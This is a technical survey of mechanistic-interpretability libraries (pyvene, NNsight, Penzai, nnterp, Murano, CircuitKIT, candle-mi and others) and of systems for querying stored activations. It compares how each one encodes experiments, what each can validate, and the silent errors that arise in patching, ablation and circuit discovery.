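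Saving the intervention writes the configuration to a file, which researchers can share on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. As the last column of the table shows, the prompt, the position and the three entries belong to the call, so they stay in the researcher's script. A constant replacement value can go in the configuration instead. Someone who received just the configuration would know only that the experiment replaced something in the MLP output of layer 0.

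Sweeps over many sites also stay in the script. To repeat a well-known causal tracing study on GPT2-XL, Wu and colleagues wrote about 20 lines of Python that loop over three kinds of component, 48 layers and seven token positions. The resulting 1,008 patched runs use 144 different configurations, and only the loop groups them into one study.

A researcher who needs an intervention that pyvene lacks can write it as a Python class. The example multiplies an activation by 0.3:

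```
class MultInt(pv.ConstantSourceIntervention):
    def forward(self, base, source=None, subspaces=None):
        return base * 0.3
```

The configuration now contains only the name `MultInt`, and the 0.3 is in the code. Another group could have a class of the same name that multiplies by 0.5, and the two configurations would look identical. A `factor` field would fix this case, but no set of fields covers every function someone might write. The previous section's method for comparing two lists of hard interventions also fails here, because no program can decide whether two arbitrary functions do the same thing.

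When the built-in types suffice, researchers can easily change the method without changing the rest of the experiment. Wu and colleagues looked for the site where Pythia-6.9B represents gender when it completes sentences like "Sarah walked because", first with linear probes and then with a trained intervention that swaps a single direction between two prompts. The probes reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and position. The swaps changed the pronoun at far fewer sites, so most of what the probes found was information that the model didn't use there.

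### NNsight: the experiment as a graph

NNsight, a library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, builds on the idea that PyTorch code already describes a graph of operations, and that an experiment can therefore be a second graph that connects to the first.

The model's *computation graph* is $C = (V, A, E)$. The *variable nodes* $V$ are values, the *apply nodes* $A$ are operations, and the edges $E$ run from values to the operations that use them and from operations to the values they produce. An experiment adds a smaller graph $C' = (V', A', E')$ of the same kind and two sets of connecting edges:

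$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A .$$

The *getters* $\mathcal{G}$ carry values from the model into the experiment, and the *setters* $\mathcal{S}$ carry results back. Joining the two graphs is called *interleaving*. With NNsight, the Llama example becomes:

```
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
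    out = lm.output.save()
```

In the version that the paper describes, nothing ran inside this block. `mlp.input` was a placeholder, and each operation on a placeholder added a node to the graph. The result, in simplified form, is this:

```
n1: get   layer 16, input of down_proj
n2: set   entries 394, 5490, 8929 of n1 at the last token to 10
n3: put   n2 into down_proj
n4: get   output of the model
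n5: save  n4
```

Here `n1` and `n4` are getters and `n3` is a setter. The formal definition only adds edges, but a setter must also cut the edge it overrides, or `down_proj` would receive both the old and the new neurons. NNsight stored the graph as JSON, a plain text format that nearly every programming language can read. Before running the experiment, it could also catch a vector of the wrong width by passing fake tensors, which have shapes but no contents, through the graph.

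Activation patching needs values from two runs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues express it in one graph by putting both prompts in the same batch. The graph reads the layer 5 values in the row for "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and writes them to layer 5 in the row for the Louvre, which changes the answer for the Louvre from "Paris" to "Rome".

### Which graphs are valid?

An operation can't run until its inputs exist, so the joined graph must not contain a cycle. Suppose an experiment reads the output of layer 20 and writes it into layer 16. Layer 20 has to wait for layer 16, which has to wait for the experiment, which has to wait for layer 20. This is a cycle, so the experimenter needs two runs.

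Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a rule meant to prevent cycles. For any getter $(v_i, a'_j)$ and any setter $(v'_k, a_l)$, the model must contain no path from $a_l$, the operation that receives the write, to $v_i$, the value that the experiment reads. The experiment must also contain no path from $v'_k$, the value written, to $a'_j$, the operation that uses the reading. The first condition forbids reading any value downstream of a write. The Llama example writes to layer 16 and then reads the model's output, so the rule as printed would reject it, along with every other experiment that makes a change and measures the effect in the same run. The software can't have enforced this condition. The quick-start example for NNsight's current release zeroes the output of layer 0 and then reads layer 6.

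Perhaps the rule applies to each edit separately. The Llama example would then pass, because its final read is not part of the edit. But some cycles would also pass. For example, one edit could copy the output of head 9.1 into the input of head 9.2, while another copies the output of 9.2 into the input of 9.1. Heads in the same layer don't depend on each other, so either edit works alone, but with both edits, each head needs the other's output before it can run.

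A cycle requires both a path through the model from a write to a read and a path through the experiment from a read back to a write. Checking the model alone, the experiment alone, or each edit alone gives wrong answers. The safe method is to join the model and the whole experiment into one graph and run a standard cycle search on it, which takes little compute.

### Running the experiment on someone else's computer

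Because the graph is separate from the model, NNsight can send it to another machine. Setting `remote=True` sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models loaded and runs many researchers' experiments on the same copy. Few groups can otherwise work with models that large. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' survey, 60.6% of the papers since February 2023 studied only models that score below 40% on the MMLU exam.

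They timed activation patching on 32 prompts from the indirect object task, using Meta's OPT models. All times are in seconds:

| Model | Loading, own cluster | Patching, own cluster | Setup, NDIF | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| OPT-2.7B | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |

For a single batch on the largest model, OPT-66B, NDIF takes about 3 seconds, compared with 26 for loading and running the model on one's own hardware. All of the gain comes from not having to load the model, since the patching itself was slower on NDIF at every model size. A researcher who has the hardware and loads OPT-66B once would spend less time overall from the 28th batch onwards, so NDIF mainly helps people who couldn't run the model at all. NDIF also ran requests one after another, so the median waiting time grew roughly in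 line with the number of users, up to the 100 tested.

NDIF was about as fast at ordinary inference as Petals, an earlier service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, but much faster when an experiment edited activations. Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's machine for editing and then back, while NDIF edits them on the server and can return just the logit difference.

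On a single machine, the encoding made almost no difference to speed. Patching Llama-3.1-8B took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds whether the library was NNsight, pyvene, TransformerLens or baukit. The engine that runs the model matters far more. *vLLM-Lens* (2026) presents a tool built on vLLM, software for serving models quickly. In its developers' test, which saved one layer's activations from a 30-billion-parameter model, the tool was 10.6 times faster than NNsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. The developers mostly left the competing libraries on default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

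### NNsight no longer builds the graph

The syntax of the example has hardly changed since 2024, but NNsight now runs it differently. According to NNsight's guide for AI coding agents, which covers version 0.5 and later, the library extracts the source code of the `with` block, compiles it, and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. When the code accesses `mlp.input`, the thread pauses until the model reaches that point and then receives the actual tensor. The page for release 0.8.4, from November 2026, also says that the code receives "the real tensor". Since NNsight no longer uses placeholders to record operations, it has no graph of operations to save as JSON.

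With the recorded graph, a Python `if` couldn't test a value from the model, because the value didn't exist yet when Python reached that line. Now an experiment can zero the last layer only if the first layer's activations are below some threshold. Ordinary loops and print statements work too.

They also have to put reads in the right order themselves. In the graph version, each read happened when the model reached the relevant module, so the order of reads in the code didn't matter. In the threaded version, code that tries to read layer 5 and then layer 2 gets stuck, because layer 2 has already run. Patching between two prompts at the same layer needs an explicit barrier, a line that makes one prompt's code wait for the other's. Without it, the program stops with an error.

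The other drawback is that users now send code to NDIF. Print statements in a remote experiment run on the server, and their output comes back as log messages. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had criticised Garçon, Anthropic's internal tool, for running users' code, arguing that users who can run arbitrary code can't safely share a copy of a model. NNsight's technical documentation now describes a whitelist of Python modules for remote runs, which limits what such code can do. The developers also added a tool that compares the user's Python version and packages with the server's. A list of tensor operations would depend much less on these.

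The change makes experiments harder to analyse, though no harder to rerun in the short term, since the code is still there. A program could read the old graph and list every site that an experiment touched. For the new version, it would have to analyse Python code, where the site may depend on a loop, a condition or a value that only exists during the run.

### Penzai: the model as data

pyvene and NNsight leave the model alone and describe the changes from outside. Penzai, which Johnson released in 2024, makes them in the model itself. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note one practical difference, that it works in JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch.

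An ordinary PyTorch model is a collection of modules plus a function that calls them in the right order. Anyone who prints the model sees the modules but not the order, nor what happens between them. A Penzai model is a tree that contains the wiring as well. The wiring consists of *combinators*, parts whose only job is to combine other parts. `Sequential([f, g])` runs `f` and then `g`, and `Residual(f)` computes $x + f(x)$. In simplified form, a transformer layer is:

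```
Sequential([
    Residual(Sequential([norm, attention])),
    Residual(Sequential([norm, mlp])),
])
```

These are the two equations for a layer from the first section, with the rescaling steps put back. An intervention is now a change to the tree. To ablate the attention part, the researcher replaces `attention` with a part that returns zero, which turns the first line into $x + 0$. To patch it, the researcher replaces it with a part that returns a stored activation. To steer, the researcher inserts a part at the end of the list that adds $v$. If two edits apply at the same place, the list shows which comes first.

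In the previous section's notation, `run(M, prompt, edits)` becomes `run(M2, prompt, [])`, where `M2` is an edited copy of the model. Anyone who prints `M2` can see where each edit is. A program can also find sites by type, such as every attention part in the tree, so it doesn't need their paths.

However, someone must first rebuild each architecture from these parts and convert its weights. A new kind of edit is also still a Python class, so a custom part hides its contents as pyvene's `MultInt` does.

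### The same site under different names

An experiment that names its sites explicitly still won't run on a model that uses different names. Most researchers get their models from Hugging Face's Transformers library, where each architecture has its own naming conventions. The list of layers is `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.layers` in Llama. pyvene's `mlp_output` hides this difference, but only for models that pyvene supports. The example in pyvene's *NDIF Integration*, which runs pyvene on top of NNsight, names the component `transformer.h[10].attn.attn_dropout.input`, so the dictionary again depends on GPT-2's source code.

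Names that stay the same can also change their meaning. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that from version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Llama and Qwen return a tensor where they used to return a tuple, a short list whose first item is that tensor. Consider this line, which should zero a layer's output at the last token of every prompt:

```
layer.output[0][:, -1] = 0
```

With a tuple, `[0]` picks out the tensor, and the rest of the index selects the last token. With a plain tensor, `[0]` picks the first prompt, and the rest selects the last of the several thousand numbers at each token. The code runs without an error in both cases. Dumas says that the change from tuple to tensor caused silent bugs in many experiments. In NNsight's documentation, the older guide treats the output of a GPT-2 layer as a tuple, while the page for release 0.8.4 describes it as a plain tensor.

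TransformerLens avoids the problem by reimplementing every architecture in its own code with uniform names, at the price of extra work for each new model and small numerical differences from the original. Murano has its own scheme of addresses. Dumas's library, nnterp, keeps the Hugging Face code and puts a dictionary of names in front of it:

```
"transformer.h"    -> "layers"
"attn"             -> "self_attn"
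"transformer.ln_f" -> "ln_final"
```

In nnterp, `layers_output[5]` is the output of layer 5 in all 26 model classes Dumas tested, and it is always a tensor. When a model loads, nnterp checks that the outputs have the expected shapes, that attention patterns sum to 1 where it can read them, that interventions change the output, and that skipping a layer doesn't let information flow backwards. According to Dumas, these tests caught the tuple change the day it came out.

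He calls them "sanity checks rather than formal correctness guarantees", which is fair, because the shape test would still pass if a researcher added a new model and swapped the names of attention and MLP. Standard names also don't make the sites equivalent. In GPT-2, an MLP reads the residual stream after attention in the same layer has added to it, while in GPT-J both read the same input. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so `mlps_output[5]` isn't what the layer adds. A script that patches `mlps_output[5]` therefore runs on all three models but does something slightly different in each.

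### Head 9.9 in each encoding

The first section's patch on head 9.9, in the version that holds the other heads fixed, shows how the encodings differ. The patch could affect only the 24 later heads, in layers 10 and 11, so the experiment needs 25 edits, one to patch head 9.9 and 24 to freeze the later heads.

In pyvene, the patched head and the 24 frozen heads are written as 25 dictionaries. A reader can see from the file whether the 24 heads were frozen, which would change the experiment, but can't tell this from the sentence "we patched head 9 of layer 9". The prompts, the END position and the logit difference remain in the script. NNsight's original graph could hold both the edits and the logit difference, since a score is just more tensor operations. In the current NNsight, the 24 frozen heads would probably be a two-line loop, which is easier to write and read, but a program would have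 to execute the loop to list the heads. In Penzai, the researcher would replace the attention parts of layers 10 and 11 with stored outputs and insert a part in layer 9 that overwrites one head.

| | What it can express | What a program can check before a run | What another group needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | any PyTorch code | very little | the script and the same model code |
| pyvene | built-in types, or any Python class | layer, component and type of edit | the configuration, the call and any custom classes |
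| NNsight, 2024 | recorded tensor operations | every operation, site and shape | the JSON file and the same module names |
| NNsight, 2026 | ordinary Python | shapes, by a trial run on fake tensors | the script, similar package versions and permitted modules |
| Penzai | any replacement part | the whole edited model, except inside custom parts | JAX and a version of the model made of combinators |

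The 2024 graph looks best for checking and comparing experiments, but its developers abandoned it for ordinary Python. For someone exploring a model, being able to write an `if` is more useful than having a file that a program can analyse. Such a file matters more when others will rely on the experiment, and pyvene's dictionaries already cover the most common case, replacing activations at known sites. If pyvene's configuration also included the prompts and positions, two groups could compare their patching experiments without reading each other's code.

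## How do typed pipelines connect the stages of a study?

The encodings in the previous section describe single experiments, such as one patch on head 9.9. A whole study also includes finding out that head 9.9 is worth patching and measuring the patch's effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues divide this work into five phases: load a model and prompts, record activations, attribute the behaviour to particular components, intervene on those components, and evaluate the effect. If researchers use a different library for each phase, they have to write extra code to translate head names between libraries, convert outputs, and run the phases in the right order.

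Murano, which came out in August 2026, replaces most of this code with a *pipeline*, a list of ready-made *steps* that run in the order given. Each step declares which results it needs and which it produces.

### Steps and a shared store

Murano's steps don't call one another. They read their inputs from a shared store, `Results`, and write their outputs back to it under fixed names. The logit lens takes two steps:

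| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| `LoadPrompts` | nothing | `prompts`, of type `PromptBatch` |
| `LogitLens` | `prompts` | `logit_lens`, of type `LogitLensResult` |

In outline, the code is:

```
results = Pipeline([LoadPrompts(texts), LogitLens(model)]).run()
plot_logit_lens(results["logit_lens"])
```

The store starts empty, and `LoadPrompts` adds the prompts. Before the second step, Murano checks that the store contains `prompts` of the right type. `LogitLens` then runs the model and stores the predictions for each chosen layer. Named results like the prompts and predictions are called *artifacts*. The plotting function runs after the pipeline has finished.

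Artifacts are more useful when one phase's results determine what the next phase does. Suppose a researcher wants to find the most important heads and then ablate them. `LogitAttribution` estimates how much each head and MLP contributes to a logit, and `SelectComponents` stores a list of the chosen components. `Ablate` reads the list and removes those components, so the researcher doesn't have to copy head numbers from one script to the next. Another step then computes the logit difference.

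The list works because Murano uses one address format. In `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1`, the parts stand for layer 5, the attention module, head 3, the query projection, and the last token position (−1 counts back from the end). Head, projection and position are optional. Murano also translates three common aliases, `residual`, `mlp_out` and `attn_out`. It stores any other module path as the researcher typed it, so those addresses may work on only one architecture.

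Steps differ in which parts of an address they accept. Only `PathPatch` uses the projection, and only for the component at the receiving end of a path. Other steps that take addresses reject a projection. `Record` takes the layer, module and position as separate arguments, while `Intervene` takes only a layer and a module.

The choice of step also specifies which components recompute after the patch, information missing from "we patched head 9 of layer 9". `Patch` inserts the new activation and recomputes everything after it. `PathPatch` holds the other heads at their old values but still recomputes the MLPs on the way to the receiving component, unless the researcher sets `freeze_mlps=True`.

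### What Murano checks

Murano's `validate()` checks a pipeline without running it by comparing the steps' declarations, and `run()` checks each step's inputs just before that step starts.

| Mistake | What happens |
|---|---|
| A step needs a result that no earlier step writes | `validate()` reports it before the run, and `run()` on reaching the step |
| A result has the wrong type for the step that reads it | the same, if the steps declare types, which is optional |
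| A step writes something other than the type it declared | no check on writing, though a later step that declares an input type may catch it |
| Two steps write under the same name | a warning, and the later result replaces the earlier one |
| An address has a part that the step can't use | the step rejects it |
| Murano has no method for saving a result to disk (a *serialiser*) | the saved file omits the result, usually with a warning, but not for simple values such as numbers |

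If the researcher lists `LogitLens` before `LoadPrompts`, `validate()` finds that no earlier step supplies `prompts`. This check saves little time in a two-step pipeline, but in a long one the researcher might otherwise discover the missing result only after hours of recording.

Suppose the researcher is patching head 9.9 and accidentally swaps the prompts passed as `clean` and `corrupt`. Both are lists of prompts, so every name and type is correct, and Murano runs the opposite experiment, copying clean activations into corrupted runs. As the first section showed, the two directions can give different results, but nothing in the output would look wrong.

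Addresses can go wrong in a similar way. When the prompts in a batch have different lengths, the software pads the shorter ones. If the padding comes at the end, `p-1` refers to a padding token in every prompt except the longest. Bayat Makou and colleagues avoided this in their study of the indirect object task by calculating the position of the last real token in each prompt.

`validate()` also assumes that the store starts empty, so it is no use for a pipeline that continues from earlier results. One of Murano's own case studies does this. It looks for a sparse autoencoder feature for California in Gemma 2 2B and then steers with it, using three pipelines with ordinary Python in between:

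1. The first pipeline runs the autoencoder on six sentences that mention California. Python code then picks the eight features that respond most to the word.
2. The second pipeline lists the three output tokens that each feature promotes most. Python code then chooses one feature.
3. The third pipeline steers the model with that feature.

The choice of feature connects the attribution phase to the intervention phase, but it happens outside the pipelines, where Murano doesn't check it. In the paper's prose, the chosen feature is the first whose three top tokens are all variants of "California", but the published code accepts a feature if any of the three is a match, and uses the first candidate if no feature qualifies. Both rules may well pick the same feature here, but they could pick different ones for another concept.

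### CircuitKIT: one record for thirteen algorithms

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a library for a narrower kind of study. CircuitKIT, released in July 2026, finds a circuit, evaluates it, and then uses it to change the model. All three stages share one type of artifact, `CircuitScores`. For a run on the indirect object task, it would contain:

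| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| task | `ioi` |
| model | `gpt2` |
| discovery algorithm | `eap-ig` |
| level of detail | `node` (whole heads and MLPs) or `neuron` |
| scores | one number for each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs |
| discovery configuration | settings such as the number of examples |

The researcher chooses among thirteen discovery algorithms by name. They belong to four families:

| Family | Algorithms | How it finds the circuit | Needs corrupted prompts |
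|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 10 | estimates the effect of patching each connection from gradients | yes |
| ACDC | 1 | removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter | yes |
| IBCircuit | 1 | trains a mask that keeps as few components as possible | no |
| CD-T | 1 | splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model | no |

EAP, short for edge attribution patching, scores the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

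$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v},$$

where $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the output of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts and $\mathcal{L}$ is the task's metric, such as the logit difference. The first factor measures how much the output of $u$ changes, and the second how sensitive the metric is to what $v$ receives. A few passes through the model give the scores for every connection, whereas ACDC needs a separate run for each connection it considers. EAP is only a linear approximation, however, and can misjudge large changes.

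Seth and colleagues have tested six of the thirteen methods on four model families and label those six stable. They have tested the other seven only on GPT-2 and the indirect object task. All thirteen produce the same type of record, so a user can switch from EAP to ACDC by changing one word.

The scores don't mean the same thing across methods. An EAP score estimates a change in the metric, while an IBCircuit score comes from a trained mask. ACDC returns a set of connections of no fixed size and doesn't naturally produce a ranking of components, so CircuitKIT has to convert its output into a fixed number of heads and MLPs. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor results in their comparison to this conversion, not to its search. A common type can therefore disadvantage a method whose output doesn't fit it.

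The word "neuron" also has two meanings in CircuitKIT. By default, it means one of the numbers that an MLP exchanges with the residual stream (768 per layer in GPT-2 small). With the setting `post_act`, it means one of the hidden values inside the MLP (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small), which is how most researchers use the word. The record includes the discovery configuration, so a reader can check which meaning a study used.

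CircuitKIT's checks on data go further than Murano's, because they examine the prompts and not just their types. Before a researcher spends computing time on discovery, CircuitKIT can grade a dataset green, yellow or red. Among other things, it checks whether:

- the clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens
- the answer is a single token
- the model already gets the answer right often enough
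- the logit difference is large enough to measure
- the pairs are all different.

The first check matters because EAP subtracts the activations position by position. By default, CircuitKIT drops pairs that don't line up. In one of its case studies, this removed 69 of 334 rows. Dropping them prevents meaningless scores, but the remaining rows may not be typical of the original dataset.

These checks can catch some unsuitable corrupted prompts that no type would exclude. If the corrupted prompts only paraphrase the clean ones, the answer stays the same and there is nothing to measure, so CircuitKIT gives a warning or an error. But the checks can't verify that a valid pair tests the right thing. For the indirect object task, swapping the roles of the two names and inserting a third name could both pass, even though they trace different information.

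### Why changing weights needs a registry

CircuitKIT can find and evaluate circuits in any of the more than two hundred models that TransformerLens supports, but it can prune far fewer models or store some of their weights at lower precision. Discovery and evaluation work widely because they only read and change activations, which TransformerLens names the same way in every model. Pruning has to change the weights, which each architecture arranges differently. For example, the Hugging Face version of GPT-2 stores the queries, keys and values of all heads in one matrix, while Llama uses three. In many newer models, several heads also share the same keys and values, so removing one head's keys would damage the others.

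CircuitKIT therefore has a *registry*, a table that lists which weight matrices belong to each component in each architecture. Its entries are full for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and what Seth and colleagues call structurally complete for Mistral, Phi, GPT-2 and Falcon. They preferred this to guessing from the matrices' names because anyone can read and check the table. A wrong guess could prune the wrong weights without causing an error.

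The pruning step accepts scores from any function that takes a model, a task and some settings and returns one number per component. CircuitKit includes fourteen such functions, one of which assigns the numbers at random. Because random scores have the same type as measured ones, a researcher can run the control experiment by replacing one function name with another.

A whole CircuitKIT study fits in a YAML file, a plain text format for settings. This one would find a circuit for the indirect object task in GPT-2, evaluate it, and prune the model:

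```
task: ioi
model: gpt2
discovery:
  level: node
  algorithm: eap
  n_examples: 200
evaluate:
  pillars: [ablation, patching]
applications:
  prune:
    sparsity: 0.2
```

Two groups could compare files like this line by line, which they can't do with Murano's Python scripts. The meanings of `ioi` and `eap` still depend on the library, and even Seth and colleagues' longer example doesn't specify a random seed or a version of CircuitKIT.

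CircuitKIT's licence may also stop some people from rerunning a study. The code is public, but the licence isn't open source. It allows research, teaching and audits, but forbids commercial exploitation and uses that weaken the safety behaviour of deployed models. Murano and the three libraries below are open source.

### Other kinds of model

Murano and CircuitKIT are built for language models, but *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) presents a library that works with any PyTorch model, including models with several inputs or outputs. Every method takes a `TensorDict`, a dictionary of named tensors, and returns another. For a chess network that outputs both a choice of move and the chances of winning, drawing and losing, Poupart could find which squares mattered for each output without special code. The library has more than 25 ready-made methods, which are easy to chain because they all use the same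 type. Sharing one type also means that type checking catches few mistakes. For example, a dictionary of gradients and a dictionary of activations are both `TensorDict`s and differ only in the names inside.

*DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for text-to-image models. These models start from random noise and remove it over many *timesteps*, running the same network at each one. An address therefore needs a timestep as well as a layer and a head, and an intervention needs a schedule for when it applies. DreamReader offers four fixed workflows: finding the components that matter, steering, training sparse autoencoders, and "stitching", which includes learning a map from one model's activations to another's.

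Researchers set up each workflow in a YAML file. Every run also logs a fingerprint that records the model, the dataset version, the random seeds, the train/test split, and the full intervention. CircuitKIT's example leaves out the seed. Prakash and colleagues don't list software versions as part of the fingerprint, though, and the change from tuples to tensors in the previous section showed how an update can alter an experiment without raising an error.

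### What a compiler can check

Python reports most mistakes only when it reaches the line that contains them. In the programming language Rust, a *compiler* translates the whole program before it runs and stops with an error if the types don't match. candle-mi, a Rust library modelled on TransformerLens, uses this to check the names of sites. For example, attention patterns in layer 5 are written `HookPoint::AttnPattern(5)`. If a researcher types `AttnPatern`, the program won't compile, so they find the mistake in seconds instead of through a failed run.

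The same site also has a text name, `"blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"`, for people who are used to TransformerLens. The compiler doesn't catch misspelt text names, because candle-mi treats any text it doesn't recognise as a custom site. A researcher who misspells the name of an activation they want to read gets an error when they ask for it with `require()` after the run. The library's hook code has no such check for edits, so an edit to a misspelt site would apparently never happen, and the site would appear to have no effect. The claim in the library's description that typos are "not silently ignored at runtime" therefore seems to be true only of the first way of writing names.

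The compiler catches fewer errors in numbers than in names. `AttnPattern(500)` compiles even if the model has only 16 layers. candle-mi's *Hook Point Reference and Intervention Walkthrough* also requires a replacement activation to have the same shape as the original, but neither the compiler nor the function that makes the replacement checks this.

Errors can still go undetected in attention knockout, which stops one token from attending to another. The researcher writes a specification with the layers, heads and token positions, and candle-mi's *intervention.rs* has a `validate()` function that checks whether they exist in the model. But the function that builds the knockout doesn't call `validate()`, and it ignores positions beyond the end of the prompt. A specification with only such positions blocks nothing, so the experiment again shows no effect.

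That function doesn't use the layer in the specification either, so the researcher has to give the layer again when attaching the knockout to the model. If the specification has layer 5 and the second line has layer 6, the knockout happens in layer 6, but the stored result gives layer 5 because it includes a copy of the specification. Both numbers have the right type and are in range, so `validate()` would pass them too. Generating the second line from the specification would be better than checking for this mistake, because it would make the mistake impossible.

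### The cost of ready-made steps

Ready-made steps make common studies shorter. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted the statements in the central code of three studies, leaving out imports, printing and shared setup:

| Study | With Murano | With another library |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every head on the indirect object task | 17 | 35 (NNsight) |
| Finding and steering with an autoencoder feature | 13 | 24 (SAELens) |
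| Steering with the truth direction | 10 | 14 (NNsight) |

They point out that these counts don't measure how easy the code is to use. The smallest saving is in the study that fits Murano's steps least well. The original truth experiment added the raw difference between two means, at the two positions around the final full stop, in layers 8 to 14. Murano's `Intervene` step rescales the direction to length 1, multiplies it by a chosen strength, and has no setting for the position. So Bayat Makou and colleagues wrote their own function for the edit. Murano requires such a function to take a tensor and an address and return a tensor, but it can contain any arithmetic, as a custom class in pyvene can.

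The patching study also partly bypasses the pipeline. A pipeline is a fixed list of steps, and this study repeats the same steps for all 144 heads, so the code calls them directly inside two Python loops. Other common experiments need custom code too. Murano's built-in feature steering adds a fixed amount of a feature's direction, so a researcher who wants to clamp the feature has to write that edit. Murano also works with one model at a time, so a Patchscope that moves an activation from one model to another doesn't fit.

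A fixed set of steps can also influence which experiments people run. Someone who wants to clamp a feature may add its direction instead because a step for that already exists, even though the two edits change the activation by different amounts (see the second section).

NNsight's developers met the same problem with their graph and switched to ordinary Python. The pipeline libraries instead allow custom code at particular points, each of which weakens the checks. One remedy is to turn custom code into a new step or task once enough people need it. CircuitKIT's task for WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, began as a separate module of about fifty lines and is now built in. In Murano, anyone can write a new step by declaring its inputs and outputs, but Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't measure how much work this takes. For an experiment that someone expects to run only once, a few lines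 of unchecked Python will usually be quicker.

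## How can weights, activations and logs be queried?

The programs in the previous sections list steps, such as running the model, reading an activation and writing it somewhere else. A database user instead describes the result they want, usually in SQL, and the software works out the steps. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2024), in *Query languages for neural networks*, compare running a network on one input to looking up one employee's salary in a database. They want researchers to also be able to ask questions about networks that resemble other database queries, such as counting the employees who earn less than a particular colleague or checking whether any two earn the same.

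A query could run over stored activations, transcripts, the network's weights, or the function the network computes. A question such as "does this feature ever fire on an input of kind K?" makes sense for most of these, but what the answer guarantees depends on which one is queried.

### Stored activations

Storing every activation takes a lot of space. Vartak, da Trindade and colleagues (2018), in *MISTIQUE*, needed 350 GB, compressed, for the activations of the image classifier VGG16 on 50,000 small images at ten points in its training. The alternative is to rerun the model for every question, which takes time. Their system, MISTIQUE, estimates which is faster. A user who wants the ten images that most strongly activate neuron 35 in layer 13 asks for that neuron's values and doesn't need to know where they come from. Leaving out the time to load the images, the two estimates for layer $i$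 are

$$t_{\text{rerun}} = t_{\text{load}} + \frac{n}{B}\sum_{s \le i} t_s, \qquad t_{\text{read}} = \frac{n\, c_i}{\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $B$ the number per batch, $t_s$ the time that layer $s$ takes for one batch, $c_i$ the size of layer $i$'s activations for one image, and $\rho$ the speed of reading from disk. For the last of VGG16's 21 layers, reading was 60 to 210 times faster than rerunning. For layer 1, rerunning was up to 2.5 times faster on some queries, because that layer has the most activations and the model reaches it almost immediately.

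By default, MISTIQUE also saves space by replacing each 2 × 2 block of an activation map with its average. This reduced the 350 GB to 58 GB, and removing duplicates reduced it to 6 GB. But if a block contains 0, 0, 0 and 4, MISTIQUE stores 1, so a search for values above 2 misses the 4. When Vartak and colleagues used the averaged activations to search for the 50 images most similar to a given one, they usually found about 75% of the right images. The answer to a query can therefore depend on a storage setting that isn't part of the query.

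A store like this supports `read` and `aggregate` from the second section, but patching and ablation still require a new run.

### Scoring neurons against hypotheses

MISTIQUE returns activations and leaves most of the analysis to the user. *DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) made one common analysis part of the query, finding neurons whose activity follows a rule that people can understand. The user writes the rule as a *hypothesis function*, which returns a number for each symbol in the input. The main test model completed SQL queries. It was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text one symbol at a time. A hypothesis function that detects the keyword SELECT turns `SELECT 1 FROM a` into six ones followed by nine zeros. DeepBase then compares these numbers with the neurons' activations, either by calculating a correlation for each neuron or by training a linear probe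 on a group of them.

Sellam and colleagues proposed a new SQL clause for this, `INSPECT`. Shortened, and with the table names written out, their example looks like this:

```
SELECT  scores.uid
INSPECT units.uid AND hypotheses.h
        USING corr OVER inputs.seq AS scores
FROM    units, hypotheses, inputs
WHERE   units.mid = 'sqlparser' AND units.layer = 0
        AND hypotheses.name = 'keywords'
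HAVING  scores.unit_score > 0.8
```

The query returns the neurons in layer 0 whose correlation with a keyword detector is above 0.8. The clause was only a proposal, and the working version was a Python function that took the same inputs and returned a table of scores.

Because the query doesn't specify how to compute the scores, DeepBase could take shortcuts. It read the texts in blocks, stopped once the scores settled, and trained many probes at the same time. In tests that varied the number of neurons, texts and hypotheses, it was on average 72 times faster than a plain Python version and 200 times faster than a version built on the database PostgreSQL, which had to scan its tables up to 121 times. These figures are mainly of historical interest because models and software have changed so much. The shortcuts didn't always apply. When Sellam and colleagues repeated an earlier study of a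 translation model, DeepBase took 55 minutes and the original scripts took 70.

Stopping early works for estimating a correlation, which settles as more data comes in, but not for checking whether a neuron's activation ever exceeds 2, because the next text could be the first to push it that high. *Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis* (2020) describes a similar difficulty in finding the most strongly activated neurons from a sample.

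Easy queries also make false positives more likely. The largest experiments compared 1,024 neurons with 190 hypotheses, or 194,560 pairs. Even if no neuron matched any hypothesis, a test with a 5% false positive rate would flag almost 10,000 pairs. Sellam and colleagues therefore added a check that changes the input. If a neuron seems to detect conjunctions, replacing "and" with "or" should change its activation less than replacing "and" with "chicken".

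They tried the check on a small network after training some of its neurons to follow a chosen rule. The network read strings of nested brackets in which digits gave the current depth. Neurons trained to signal a depth of 4 scored well but failed the check, apparently because they had learned to recognise the character "4". The query correctly found neurons that matched the hypothesis function on the data, but the hypothesis was the wrong explanation.

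### Transcripts of agent runs

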